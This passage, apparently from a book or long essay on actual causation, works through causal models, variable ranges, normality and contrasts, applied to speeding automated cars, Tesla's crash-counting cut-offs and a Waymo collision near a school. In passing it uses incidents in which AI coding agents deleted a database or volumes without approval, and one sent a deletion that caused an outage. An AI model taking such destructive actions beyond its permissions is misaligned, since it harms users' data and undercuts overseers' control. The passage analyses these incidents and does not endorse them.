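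Adding a third value, 2, for some other order solves the problem. The soldiers' action now follows this rule:

*A* = *M* if *M* ≠ 0, and *A* = *S* if *M* = 0.

The new value also changes which orders count as causes. In the two-valued model, the march is overdetermined, like the deletion of the database by two agents, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition makes each order part of a joint cause. In the three-valued model, changing the major's order to 2 stops the march, so *M* = 1 is a but-for cause. Changing the sergeant's order makes no difference while the major's stands, so the sergeant's order is not part of any cause. (It is still a cause under the 2005 version of the definition, which lets the analyst suppose that the major kept silent.) This can also happen when an AI agent receives the same instruction from a user and from the company that deployed it, and its developer built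 it to follow the company in any conflict. Whether the user helped to cause the result may depend on whether the causal model has a value for a conflicting instruction.

In their other case, a homeowner finds his front door stuck. A normal push will not open it, but a solid push with the shoulder will. If all that matters is whether the door opens, a variable with two values, solid push or no solid push, is enough. But suppose he also forgot to disarm an alarm that goes off at any push. "No solid push" now covers both a normal push, which sets off the alarm, and leaving the door alone, which does not. The variable therefore needs three values: no push, normal push and solid push.

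Philosophers have disputed whether a push and a hard push are one event under two descriptions or two separate events. Halpern and Hitchcock regard this as a pseudoproblem. They ask instead whether the model describes the effects of interventions correctly and unambiguously. The answer depends on which outcomes the model contains, so two values for the push were enough only until someone asked about the alarm.

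### A car over the limit

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 18 m/s (about 65 km/h) where the limit is 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a person steps into the road 30 metres ahead. The car takes 1 second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At a speed of *v*, it covers *v* metres before the brakes act and *v*²/14 metres while braking, so its stopping distance is

*v* + *v*²/14.

If this comes to more than 30 metres, the car hits the person at a speed of √(*v*² − 14(30 − *v*)). For three possible speeds, the results are:

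| Speed | Stopping distance | Result | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 m/s | 18 + 23.1 = 41.1 m | Hits the person | √156 ≈ 12.5 m/s |
| 15 m/s | 15 + 16.1 = 31.1 m | Hits the person | √15 ≈ 3.9 m/s |
| 10 m/s | 10 + 7.1 = 17.1 m | Stops in time | – |

Let *V* be the car's speed, let *Y* = 1 if the car hits the person, and leave the distance, reaction time and braking in the context. If the range of *V* is {15, 18}, the only alternative to the actual speed of 18 is the legal limit of 15. Setting *V* to 15 leaves *Y* at 1, so the speed was not a cause of the collision. If the range is {10, 15, 18} and the facts of the crash are the same, setting *V* to 10 changes *Y* to 0, so the speed was a but-for cause.

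With the range {15, 18}, the company that runs the car can argue that the car would have hit the person even at a legal speed. Blame then moves to whatever else the model includes, such as the person's step into the road or the one-second delay, for which the sensor supplier might be responsible. If the range includes 10, the company must explain why its software did not slow down where people might step out. But a car that kept to the limit would then also have caused the collision by its speed, so this version has little to do with speeding. It also gives the injured person a reason to criticise the authority that set the limit at 15.

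*Y* has the same value for a bump and a violent impact. A finer variable, *I*, measures injury, with 0 for no injury, 1 for a minor one and 2 for a severe one. If injuries are severe when the impact speed is above 8 m/s, driving at 18 m/s results in a severe injury and driving at 15 m/s results in a minor one. So even with the range {15, 18}, the car's speeding caused the severe injury, though it did not cause the collision. Under this version, the company is to blame for breaking the limit. A court that accepted it might make the company pay for the difference between a minor injury and a severe one.

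The verdict about the collision also depends on how far away the person was. At 32 metres, the car could have stopped from 15 m/s but not from 18, so speeding would have caused the collision under either range. Investigators can settle the distance by measuring skid marks or reading the car's sensor logs, but they can't settle by measurement whether 10 m/s belongs in the range.

A variable's range can also exclude a factor as a cause if every value in the range presupposes that factor. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a man named Jones who dies shortly before his 80th birthday. The counterfactual theory seems to imply that his birth caused his death, since he would not have died then if he had never been born. But a coroner's variable has two values, that Jones dies at that time or that he goes on living, and both presuppose his birth. In a model with this variable, his birth cannot be a cause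 of his death. Similarly, if the two outcomes in the crash are "the car hits the person" and "the car stops in time", both presuppose a car on that road. The company's decision to send it out then cannot be a cause, even if the decision was reckless.

### What would "not speeding" have meant?

Investigators often leave out the numbers and ask whether the crash would have happened if the car had not been speeding. In this case the question has no single answer, because "not speeding" covers both 15 m/s, at which the car hits the person, and 10 m/s, at which it stops in time.

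*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) sets out when it is safe to merge values in this way. In one of its examples, a fine description distinguishes aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, while a coarse one records only whether a person took aspirin. The coarse description is safe if every dose would have had the same outcome for that person. If two doses would have had different outcomes, the coarse model cannot define the outcome of taking aspirin, because it would have to be both 0 and 1. "Not speeding" has the same problem, because it merges speeds at which the collision would have happened with speeds at which it would not.

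In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines treat total cholesterol as the sum of two kinds, LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. A treatment that lowers the total by reducing LDL should help the patient, while one that reduces HDL by the same amount should do harm. Lowering total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies how it is lowered. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) warn more generally that a modeller should not replace several variables with their sum if different settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

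It may even be impossible to change one variable alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, divide a person's day into hours of work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The hours must add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise must replace an hour of something else, and its effect on health depends partly on what it replaces. The same problem affects the claim that an AI company should have spent another month testing a product. The company might have delayed the launch or spent less time fixing bugs, and these could have had opposite effects on safety.

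The PocketOS model becomes ambiguous in this way if *C* = 0 just means "Railway asks for confirmation", which could be a typed prompt or an approval by text message. Two engineers could then disagree about whether the missing confirmation caused the loss while thinking of different kinds of confirmation.

### Proportionality

The drawback of fine descriptions is that they can include details that made no difference. If the car was going at 18.3 m/s, naming that exact speed as the cause suggests that the last 0.3 m/s mattered. *Mental Causation* (1992), by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, argues that a cause should be proportional to its effect, which roughly means that it includes enough detail to account for the effect and no more. His best-known example is a pigeon that pecks at anything red and happens to see something scarlet. James Woodward later put the idea in terms of variables, arguing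 that a good choice of values shows how the effect would have differed if the cause had been different, without separating values that lead to the same effect.

Solving *v* + *v*²/14 = 30 shows that the car cannot stop in time above about 14.7 m/s, so the proportional cause of the collision is that the car was going faster than that. The threshold for a severe injury is about 16.1 m/s. The legal limit lies between these two speeds, so "speeding" is not proportional to either outcome. A car at exactly 15 m/s hits the person without speeding, and a car at 15.5 m/s is speeding but causes only a minor injury. A traffic court still needs to know whether the car was speeding, because that is what the law forbids.

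Critics, including Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober in *Against Proportionality* (2012), have objected to using proportionality as a requirement on causes. It would be strange to say that the collision happened because the car was going faster than 14.7 m/s, but deny that its speed of 18.3 m/s had anything to do with it. Proportionality is easier to defend as advice on which of several true causal statements to put in a report.

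Laura Franklin-Hall's objection, in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2016), bears more directly on the choice of range. Whether a cause counts as proportional depends on which values the variable can take. If the range is {10, 18}, then "18 m/s" is proportional to the collision, because each speed leads to a different outcome. If 15 is added, "18 m/s" becomes too specific, because 15 and 18 lead to the same outcome. A lawyer who wants to blame the exact speed can therefore make it proportional by leaving 15 out. Proportionality can help an investigator group the values once the range is settled, but not decide which values to include.

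### When a coarser model is safe

Every accident report leaves out detail, so investigators need to know when they can do so without getting false results. Beckers and Halpern study this question under the name of causal abstraction. They start with a detailed, low-level model, a simpler, high-level one, and a function, τ, that translates each state of the detailed model into a state of the simpler one. The modeller can intervene in the detailed model, work out the result and translate it, or translate the intervention first and work out the result in the simpler model. If both methods give the same answer for every intervention of interest, in every context, the simpler model is a faithful abstraction.

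Here are two ways of merging the three speeds:

| Speed | Collision? | Over the limit of 15? | Over 14.7? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | No | No | No |
| 15 m/s | Yes | No | Yes |
| 18 m/s | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Dividing the speeds at 14.7 passes the test for the collision. Setting the speed to 15 leads to a collision in the detailed model, as "over 14.7" does in the simpler one, and the models also agree on the other two speeds. Dividing the speeds at the legal limit fails the test. Both 10 and 15 translate into "not over the limit", so whatever outcome the simpler model assigns to that value will be wrong for one of them.

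Beckers and Halpern specify which interventions are "of interest" by attaching a list of allowed interventions to each model. The list might include only those within somebody's control. One of their examples has 99 voters in three groups and a campaign that can run two advertisements. A coarse model keeps only each group's total vote and the winner. It can represent the effect of running an advertisement, but it has no clear counterpart to changing one particular voter's vote, so it works only if nobody needs to know the effect of such a change. Similarly, an investigator could make "not speeding" unambiguous by allowing only the speeds 15 and 18. But this would also settle the verdict, because with only those two speeds allowed, the car's speed is not a cause of the collision.

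Real systems seldom meet the requirement exactly. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) therefore measure how far a coarse model's predictions can differ from those of a detailed one. Their example is El Niño, a climate pattern used to summarise wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points in the Pacific. Many different wind patterns count as the same coarse state, so the coarse model predicts their effects only approximately. For a crash, an approximation may be good enough at 10 m/s, where the car would have stopped with 13 metres to spare, but not at 15 m/s, where it would have overshot by one metre.

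Even a coarse model that predicts interventions perfectly can give a different verdict about what caused a particular event. The Cost Explorer outage provides an example, with the earlier supposition that an engineer would have sent the deletion command if Kiro had not. The equations were *H* = 1 − *D* and *O* = min(*P*, max(*D*, *H*)), where *D* is Kiro's command, *H* the engineer's, *P* the permission and *O* the outage. Now leave the engineer out. One of the two would always have sent the command, so max(*D*, *H*) is always 1, and the equation shortens to

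*O* = *P*.

This model correctly predicts the result of any intervention on Kiro's command, the permission, or both. But the command no longer qualifies as a cause, because the model has no *H* for the analyst to hold at its actual value of 0. A manager trying to prevent the next outage can use either model to predict what a narrower permission would do, but identifying what caused this outage requires a model that includes the engineer.

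Merging values is less likely to change the verdict than dropping variables. Suppose the coarse model keeps every variable, merges only values that always have the same effects on the rest of the model, and passes the test for all interventions. Then the modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives the same verdicts in both models about any outcome the coarse model can describe, because every setting an analyst tries in one model has a counterpart in the other.

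*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour, 2025) presents a program that searches for the causes of safety failures in systems with random behaviour, including a simulated F-16 autopilot. It uses a probabilistic definition of causation related to Halpern and Pearl's. The program searches a coarse model first. Any cause it finds there is also a cause in the detailed model, but the coarse model can miss causes, so if the program finds none, it refines the model and searches again. This approach improves efficiency by up to 95 percent. Similarly, a human investigator who finds no cause in a coarse account of an accident should not yet clear anyone.

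### Was driver assistance in use?

Statistics on driver-assistance crashes depend on a similar choice about time. Drivers sometimes take over just before an impact, and sometimes the system gives up control by itself. Whoever counts the crashes in which a system was "in use" must therefore decide how recently it has to have been active. This cut-off reduces a continuous variable, the time since the system was last active, to yes or no.

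The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. A failed attempt to switch the system on during that period also counts. This rule is in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, and NHTSA kept the 30-second period in a 2026 filing about the order.

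In its own safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, if the system was active "at any point within five seconds leading up to a collision event", as quoted in *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. Tesla used the same cut-off for Autopilot, its older system, in its 2020 Impact Report, which counted any crash in which Autopilot "was deactivated within 5 seconds before a crash" and described this as conservative. NHTSA's order covers FSD too, because Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard for European regulators, classes it as a Level 2 system, one that steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises.

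For a crash serious enough to appear in both counts, the two rules compare as follows:

| What happened before the crash | Reportable to NHTSA? | An FSD crash for Tesla? |
|---|---|---|
| System switched off 3 seconds before | Yes | Yes |
| System switched off 12 seconds before | Yes | No |
| System switched off 40 seconds before | No | No |
| Driver tried to switch it on 8 seconds before, but it refused | Yes | No, since it was never active |

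The two organisations use the numbers for different purposes. NHTSA is looking for possible defects, so it can include many crashes that turn out to have nothing to do with the system. At 18 m/s, a car travels 540 metres in 30 seconds, and a driver who has steered it for that long may well have caused the crash alone. Tesla wants to compare the crash rate with FSD to the rate when people drive its cars manually. If Tesla counts a crash 12 seconds after a handover as manual, its cut-off lowers the crash rate for FSD and raises the rate for manual driving.

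Tesla says it chose five seconds to allow for the time drivers need to recognise a hazard and take control (quoted by the safety engineer Koopman in *New Tesla FSD safety data*). For 109 crashes with enough data, NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot estimated how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The estimate was five seconds or more in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19. So a driver could sometimes notice a hazard, switch the system off and still crash more than five seconds later. But the figures don't show when anyone switched the system off, so we can't use them to work out how many crashes Tesla's cut-off misses.

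In fairness, Tesla applies the same five seconds when it scores drivers for safe driving. According to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*, the score leaves out the time with driver assistance engaged and the five seconds after it is disengaged. Tesla's crash count is harder to reconcile with its view of responsibility. Tesla calls the level of automation "a delineation of responsibility", and at Level 2 the driver keeps full responsibility for supervising the system. A crash can therefore count against FSD in Tesla's statistics while Tesla holds the driver responsible for it.

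The two counts also define the outcome differently. NHTSA's order covers any crash in which a vehicle strikes a pedestrian or cyclist, even if no airbag deploys. Tesla's "major collisions" are those that set off an airbag or a similar one-time restraint. If the car in the invented crash had been a Tesla on FSD, the company would have had to report the crash to NHTSA, but would have counted it as major only if it set off an airbag or such a restraint. These thresholds can also change past statistics. Goodall (2023) found that when Tesla revised its past safety reports in January 2022, it removed some crashes for not meeting its airbag or restraint threshold and corrected some double counting.

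Neither cut-off is enough to show that a system caused a crash. Suppose that one car's system shuts off three seconds before the car hits a barrier, too late for the driver to steer away, and that another driver switches the system off on a clear road and swerves into a ditch three seconds later. Both crashes count as "in use" under either rule, but only the first driver has much of a case against the manufacturer. Tesla could at least publish its crash rates with cut-offs of five, ten and thirty seconds, so that readers could see how much the comparison with manual driving depends on the cut-off it chose.

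## Which alternatives to what happened should count?

Two investigators can agree on a model's variables, ranges and equations and still name different causes, because they compare what happened with different alternatives. For the automated car that hit a person at 18 m/s, one might compare that speed with the legal limit of 15 m/s and the other with 10 m/s.

### This rather than that

Schaffer, whose case of the two officers came up earlier, argues in *Contrastive Causation* (2005) that a causal claim is incomplete until it specifies these alternatives, or contrasts. Most philosophers treat causation as a relation between two things, a cause and an effect. Schaffer treats it as a relation between four: *c* rather than *c*\* causes *e* rather than *e*\*. For a but-for cause, a modeller can test such a claim by checking that *X* = *x* and *Y* = *y* actually hold, and that setting *X* to the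 contrast *x*′ would have given *Y* the value *y*′. For the car, the test gives three results:

- Driving at 18 m/s rather than 10 caused the car to hit the person rather than stop in time.
- Driving at 18 m/s rather than 15 did not cause the car to hit the person rather than stop in time.
- Driving at 18 m/s rather than 15 caused a severe injury rather than a minor one.

These statements are all true, so the two investigators do not contradict each other. A court would still have to decide which contrast matters for compensation, and Schaffer's formula doesn't determine which one does.

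The formula also accounts for omissions, which have long troubled philosophers because it is odd for something that did not happen to cause anything. If a gardener naps and the flowers die, Schaffer can say that napping rather than watering caused them to die rather than live. The nap is a real event, and the phrase "failure to water" specifies the alternative to compare it with.

### Spaces of possibilities

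Naming the contrast does not always settle the verdict, because the result of changing something can depend on what else we treat as possible. Jenn McDonald builds an argument on this point in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*. A definition such as Halpern and Pearl's gives model-relative verdicts, which can be true in one causal model of a situation and false in another. To reach a claim that is not relative to a model, most theorists add that something is a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. An apt model is fit to support causal claims about the real situation, and everyone agrees that it must at least be accurate.

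For McDonald, an accurate model must meet Hitchcock's two conditions: its variables have their true values, and its statements about what would have happened otherwise are true. She also requires that the values of each variable exclude each other and cover every alternative. Different variables must stand for distinct things, so a model can't have one variable for an apple's being red and another for its being crimson.

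Whether a model meets these conditions depends on which possibilities we allow. In one of McDonald's examples, a switch lights one lamp when it is up and another when it is down. There is a single piece of copper wire, which can close only one circuit at a time, so the lamps can't both be on and their states belong in one variable. If we allow for a second piece of wire, both lamps could be on at once, and they need separate variables. McDonald calls the space of possibilities we allow a modal profile.

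Her pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things. She lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips, and when she sees a scarlet chip, she pecks it. Let *X* = 1 if the chip is red and *Y* = 1 if Alice pecks, with each 0 otherwise, and let the equation be *Y* = *X*. The equation implies that Alice would peck if the chip were red. That is true if we hold the factory's output fixed, because the only red chip it makes is scarlet, but false if the chip could have been any colour, because Alice would ignore a crimson one.

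The model is therefore accurate relative to the factory yard. If one accurate model is enough to establish causation, then the chip's being red caused Alice to peck, without qualification. That conclusion is misleading, because anyone who relied on it to feed her with crimson chips would fail.

McDonald's other main example, which she takes from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, yields a cause that is irrelevant rather than too general. The Queen asks the Prince of Wales to water her plant. He agrees, but eats biscuits instead, and the plant dies. McDonald adds that the greenhouse is unlocked only from 12:00 to 12:20, that the palace serves biscuits only during those 20 minutes, and that the fastest runner would need 20 minutes to get from one to the other. Let *X* = 1 if the Prince eats biscuits and 0 if he waters the plant, and let *Y* = 1 if the plant dies. If these facts are held fixed,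 *Y* = *X* is accurate, so eating biscuits is a cause of the plant's death in this model. The model must also exclude his doing neither, since the locks and timetable only stop him from doing both. If he could have watered the plant while eating biscuits, eating them would no longer be a cause.

An incident report could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an engineer was in a budget meeting when she should have been checking an AI agent's changes, and she couldn't do both. If the report's writer holds her calendar fixed, they will conclude that the meeting caused the outage. But cancelling budget meetings would help only if she used the time to check the changes.

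McDonald concludes that causation itself is relative to a modal profile, the set of possibilities under consideration. Other theorists hold that each case has a single correct causal verdict, and they restrict which possibilities can support it.

### Ranking alternatives by normality

Halpern and Hitchcock restrict the alternatives by ranking them by normality. Halpern added normality to the Halpern-Pearl definition in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), and he and Hitchcock developed the idea in *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013). They call an assignment of values to all of a model's endogenous variables a world. In their normality ordering, *s* ⪰ *s*′ means that world *s* is at least as normal as world *s*′. Every world is at least as normal as itself, and if *s* ⪰ *s*′ and *s*′ ⪰ *s*″, then *s* ⪰ *s*″. Some pairs of worlds may not be comparable.

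Clause AC2 requires a change to *X* that removes the outcome. Halpern and Hitchcock call the resulting world a witness. With the ordering, the witness must also be at least as normal as the actual world.

For example, a man usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00. One day the traffic is unusually bad and he gets home at 6:10. He would have been on time with ordinary traffic, and also if he had left at 5:20. Ordinary traffic is more normal than what happened, so the bad traffic counts as a cause. Leaving at 5:20 would have been unusual for him, so that alternative does not count, and his leaving at 5:30 is not a cause.

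The ordering also grades the remaining causes. People should be more willing to name a cause when its best witness is more normal. This grading could provide the ranking of causes that the PocketOS model lacked.

The ranking of worlds then depends on what "normal" means, and Halpern and Hitchcock deliberately let the word cover several things. It can mean statistically common, or in keeping with a law, a moral rule or an institution's policy. For a machine such as an engine, it can mean working as it is supposed to. When these standards conflict, the modeller has to choose between them or leave the worlds unranked.

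### When nobody made the check

Omissions show how much the choice matters. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a homeowner goes on holiday during hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. Let *H* = 1 if the weather is hot, *W* = 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and *D* = 1 if they die. Then

*D* = min(*H*, 1 − *W*).

Both the heat and the neighbour's omission are but-for causes. Philosophers nevertheless disagree about the omission, and Halpern and Hitchcock represent four positions as four ways of ranking the same worlds:

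| Position | Ranking | Is the neighbour's omission a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Watering is less normal than not watering | No |
| Omissions are causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | Watering is about as normal as cool weather | Yes, about as much as the heat |
| Omissions have a secondary status (Dowe, Hall) | Watering is normal enough to count, but cool weather is more normal | Yes, but less than the heat |
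| It depends on what the neighbour should have done (McGrath) | Watering is normal if, for instance, she had promised to do it | Only if she was supposed to water them |

The view that omissions are always causes implausibly implies that all the other neighbours, whom nobody asked, killed the flowers too. The table's first row is the least convincing. In *Causation and the Problem of Disagreement*, Fischer doubts that Moore thinks doing nothing is generally more normal than acting, since people breathe more often than not and the law sometimes requires them to help. Moore's objection to treating omissions as causes is about what kind of thing can be a cause.

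It can also be hard to say what counts as an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether an action hero who survives poison gas by holding her breath has done something or merely failed to breathe. The PocketOS agent raises the same difficulty because it both sent a deletion command and failed to stop and ask, and either description fits *A* = 1.

McGrath's position is closest to how people talk about missed safety checks. In the Cost Explorer outage, a world with the usual second approval is more normal than what happened, so the missing review also passes the stricter test if a reviewer would have refused the deletion.

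Railway's missing confirmation prompt is harder to classify because, according to The Daily WTF, most cloud providers lack one too. If "normal" means common, a world with the prompt is less normal than the actual one, so the missing prompt was not a cause of PocketOS's loss, but it was a cause if "normal" means what a careful provider ought to do. With a normality ordering, what other providers do can decide whether Railway's design was a cause, not just how much blame Railway deserves.

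A purely statistical ordering therefore has the unwelcome consequence that a safeguard's absence can never be a cause of harm if no company in the industry installs it. An American appeals court rejected a similar defence to negligence in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). It held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios.

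A reputation for unreliability creates a similar problem. The philosopher Jonathan Livengood asked Halpern and Hitchcock whether a neighbour who was asked to water the flowers, but whom everybody knew to be unreliable, could escape responsibility by being regularly negligent. They suspect that she is no less morally culpable, but that people would see her as less of a cause and assign some causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose her. If they are right, each well-publicised failure of coding agents makes people attribute the next one less to the agent and more to whoever gave it access.

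### Do norms belong in a verdict about causes?

Halpern and Hitchcock raise the main objection to their own approach, which is that relying on norms seems to make causation subjective and value-laden. Causation is supposed to be an objective feature of the world, but people disagree about norms, and institutions invent many of them. Relying on norms could also lead an accident inquiry to count the same fault twice. An investigator might call a company's omission a cause because it broke a rule, and then blame the company both for breaking the rule and for causing the harm.

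The technical case for accepting norms rests on pairs of situations that have the same equations but seem to have different causes. In one example, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a victim's coffee. A bodyguard, unaware of this, adds an antidote, and the victim survives. Let *A* = 1 if the assassin leaves the poison out, *B* = 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and *V* = 1 if the victim survives. Then

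*V* = max(*A*, *B*).

The same equation describes the two agents that both deleted the database, where each command was at least part of a cause. But most people think the antidote did nothing, because there was no poison. A normality ordering separates the cases. The only witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote, and a world with poison in the coffee is not at least as normal as what happened. Similarly, a company may want to say that its filter prevented a disaster on a day when nobody sent a dangerous request.

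Thomas Blanchard and Schaffer, in *Cause without Default* (2017), argue that theorists should correct the model instead. The antidote case can illustrate their strategy. Add a variable *N*, with *N* = 1 if the antidote neutralises poison, so that

*N* = min(1 − *A*, *B*)

*V* = max(*A*, *N*).

In the actual case, *A* = 1, *B* = 1 and *N* = 0. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, the analyst can hold *N* at 0 and set *A* to 0, which gives *V* = max(0, 0) = 0. The assassin's restraint is therefore a cause by itself. The definition excludes the antidote without any appeal to what is normal. The antidote isn't a cause by itself, because the victim survives whenever there is no poison, and it can't be part of a larger cause with the restraint, because that cause would not be minimal.

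Fischer summarises two further complaints from Blanchard and Schaffer. The first is that "normal" has so many meanings that it gives a theorist "leeway to hand-write the result she wants". The second is that if people name rule-breakers as causes more readily than others, this may be a bias that interferes with an ordinary, norm-free idea of causation. Blanchard (2021) acknowledges in *Invariance and Causation by Absence* that how much normality contributes to judgments about absences is an empirical question. Nappo (2016) adds in *Causal Models and Default* that normality orderings predict conflicting intuitions in cases where people's causal judgments are firm.

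However, Blanchard and Schaffer need a rule for choosing variables, and their rule is hard to separate from normality. Suppose flowers die because a gardener did not water them. The Queen of England did not water them either. To avoid naming her as a cause, Blanchard and Schaffer say that an apt model includes only possibilities we are willing to take seriously, and that the Queen watering the flowers is not one of them. Fischer replies that what we take seriously presumably depends on what we consider normal. Someone who believed that watering the flowers was the Queen's job would include a variable for her and none for the gardener, and this odd belief would distort the model's equations as well as the verdict. Fischer concludes that if norms must enter somewhere, it is better to keep them in a separate ordering.

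This is close to Halpern and Hitchcock's own answer. They accept that their account makes verdicts about actual causation partly subjective, but deny that this is a defect. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), they call the causal model "the objective core of causation". The ordering does not change any equation, so two people with different values can still agree on what every intervention would have done. People look for actual causes partly to find out what to correct, so it makes sense to consider what ought to have happened. Halpern and Hitchcock also deny that any choice of norms is acceptable, because a lawyer would have to defend that choice just like a choice of variables.

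Their approach requires norms that we can apply before we know the cause. A departmental rule about who may take pens meets this requirement, but "don't cause problems" does not, because we can't tell who broke it until we know who caused the problem. Similarly, to decide whether an AI agent caused a data loss, we can use the rule "agents must not delete volumes without approval" but not the rule "agents must not cause data loss".

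Fischer's reply is persuasive for accident inquiries. If investigators leave a possibility out of the model because they find it far-fetched, readers have no stated judgment to dispute. If they include it and rank it as abnormal, anyone who disagrees can change the ranking and see what follows.

### The Waymo collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a "fully attentive human driver in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo says this difference demonstrates its system's safety benefit.

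Two US agencies opened investigations. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published preliminary findings on 3 March. Its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) confirms the 17 mph but does not give the speed at contact or determine the probable cause. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened that agency's investigation on 28 January into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time.

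Waymo and NHTSA are comparing the same car with different alternatives. Removing the car altogether provides a third comparison:

| Instead of the Waymo car at 17 mph | Contact with the child? | What the comparison puts in question |
|---|---|---|
| A modelled attentive human at the same speed | Yes, at about 14 mph, according to Waymo | How fast the system reacts and brakes |
| The same Waymo car at 15 mph | Probably not | How the system chooses its speed near a school |
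| No car | No | Waymo's decision to operate there |

In Schaffer's terms, having Waymo's system drive rather than the modelled human caused contact at under 6 mph rather than 14 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, this is to the company's credit. The NTSB has footage from the car and a school camera, so it could check the speed at contact.

Waymo does not name its model. It may be NIEON, which Waymo's Trent Victor describes in slides as a simulated driver who is unimpaired and whose eyes are always on the conflict. Such a driver is normal in the sense of doing what drivers should, but few real people are always that attentive, so the baseline sets a high standard for reactions. A rough calculation shows how much the comparison depends on reaction time. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s² from 17 mph, the car needs about 3.6 metres to slow to 6 mph, while the human has only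 about 1.3 metres in which to slow to 14 mph. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds, so the modelled human brakes about 0.3 seconds later.

The baseline sets a much lower standard for speed. "In this same situation" appears to mean that the human also arrives at 17 mph, which takes for granted what NHTSA is asking about. A careful person who noticed the school, the children, the crossing guard and the stopped cars might have been driving more slowly. With the braking distance that Waymo's figures imply, even the modelled human would have stopped in time from 9 mph, since √(17² − 14²) ≈ 9.6. So "a human driver" is as ambiguous as "not speeding" was, because an attentive human could hit the girl harder than Waymo's car did or not hit her at all, depending on their approach speed.

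By the same method, the car would have stopped before contact from any speed up to √(17² − 6²) ≈ 15.9 mph if it had braked just as hard over the same distance. A slower car also covers less ground before its brakes act, so the true threshold is probably a little higher. The published speeds are rounded, but they suggest that driving at 17 mph rather than 15 was a but-for cause of the contact.

The comparison with 15 mph is relevant because a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) before the point where the car hit the girl, where the limit was 25 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) infers that the car was probably over the limit moments earlier. That is possible, but the NTSB has not made that finding. The car had just turned left after dropping off a passenger at a stop sign, so it may still have been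 speeding up. At a gentle 1 m/s², it could have gone from 15 to 17 mph within about 21 feet of leaving the zone.

Under Halpern and Hitchcock's rule, the speed can count as a cause even if the car never broke a limit, because the alternative only has to be at least as normal as what happened. Driving at 15 mph beside a school at drop-off time surely is. Whether Waymo deserves blame for the extra 2 mph is a separate question, and the 25-mph limit is a point in its favour.

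The agencies' descriptions of the street also affect what looks normal. NHTSA says the girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, which had video, describes five vehicles queueing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed between it and the Chevrolet Suburban stopped ahead. Double-parking breaks a rule, so in NHTSA's version the SUV's position is abnormal and a good candidate for a cause. In the NTSB's version, the Suburban was waiting its turn, as drivers are supposed to.

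If the alternative is that the car wasn't there, Waymo's decision to operate on that street was a cause of the contact, but the same is true of any trip that ends in a collision. A critic could strengthen the case against Waymo by arguing that driverless cars should stay away from schools at drop-off time, which would make their absence the norm. It also matters what would have taken the car's place. The Waymo had just dropped someone off in front of the school. If that passenger would otherwise have come in a car with a human driver, that driver could have been on the same street at 8:30, and whether the girl was hit would again depend on how fast the driver was going.

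## What happens when variables are added, split or merged?

Investigators rarely build a complete causal model at the first attempt. They may add variables after a host releases its server logs, or after an engineer notices that what looked like one fault was really two. The events themselves haven't changed, and the earlier equations may all still be correct, but the new variables can change which events count as causes and how much responsibility each party bears.

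### Whose rock hit the bottle?

The standard example of preemption comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and both aim perfectly. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters the bottle. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later. Most people say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

The simplest model has three variables. *ST* = 1 if Suzy throws, *BT* = 1 if Billy throws, and *BS* = 1 if the bottle shatters. Either throw is enough, so

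*BS* = max(*ST*, *BT*).

The equation is the same as for the two agents that deleted a database at the same instant, so the verdicts are the same. The two throws are a joint cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of 2015, and each throw is a cause under the 2005 version. Both versions treat Suzy and Billy alike because nothing in the model distinguishes them.

Halpern and Pearl's solution is to add two variables for what the rocks did. *SH* = 1 if Suzy's rock hits the bottle, and *BH* = 1 if Billy's rock hits the bottle while it is still intact. The equations become

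*SH* = *ST*

*BH* = min(*BT*, 1 − *SH*)

*BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*).

In the actual case, *ST* = *BT* = *SH* = *BS* = 1 and *BH* = 0. The tests under the modified definition give these results:

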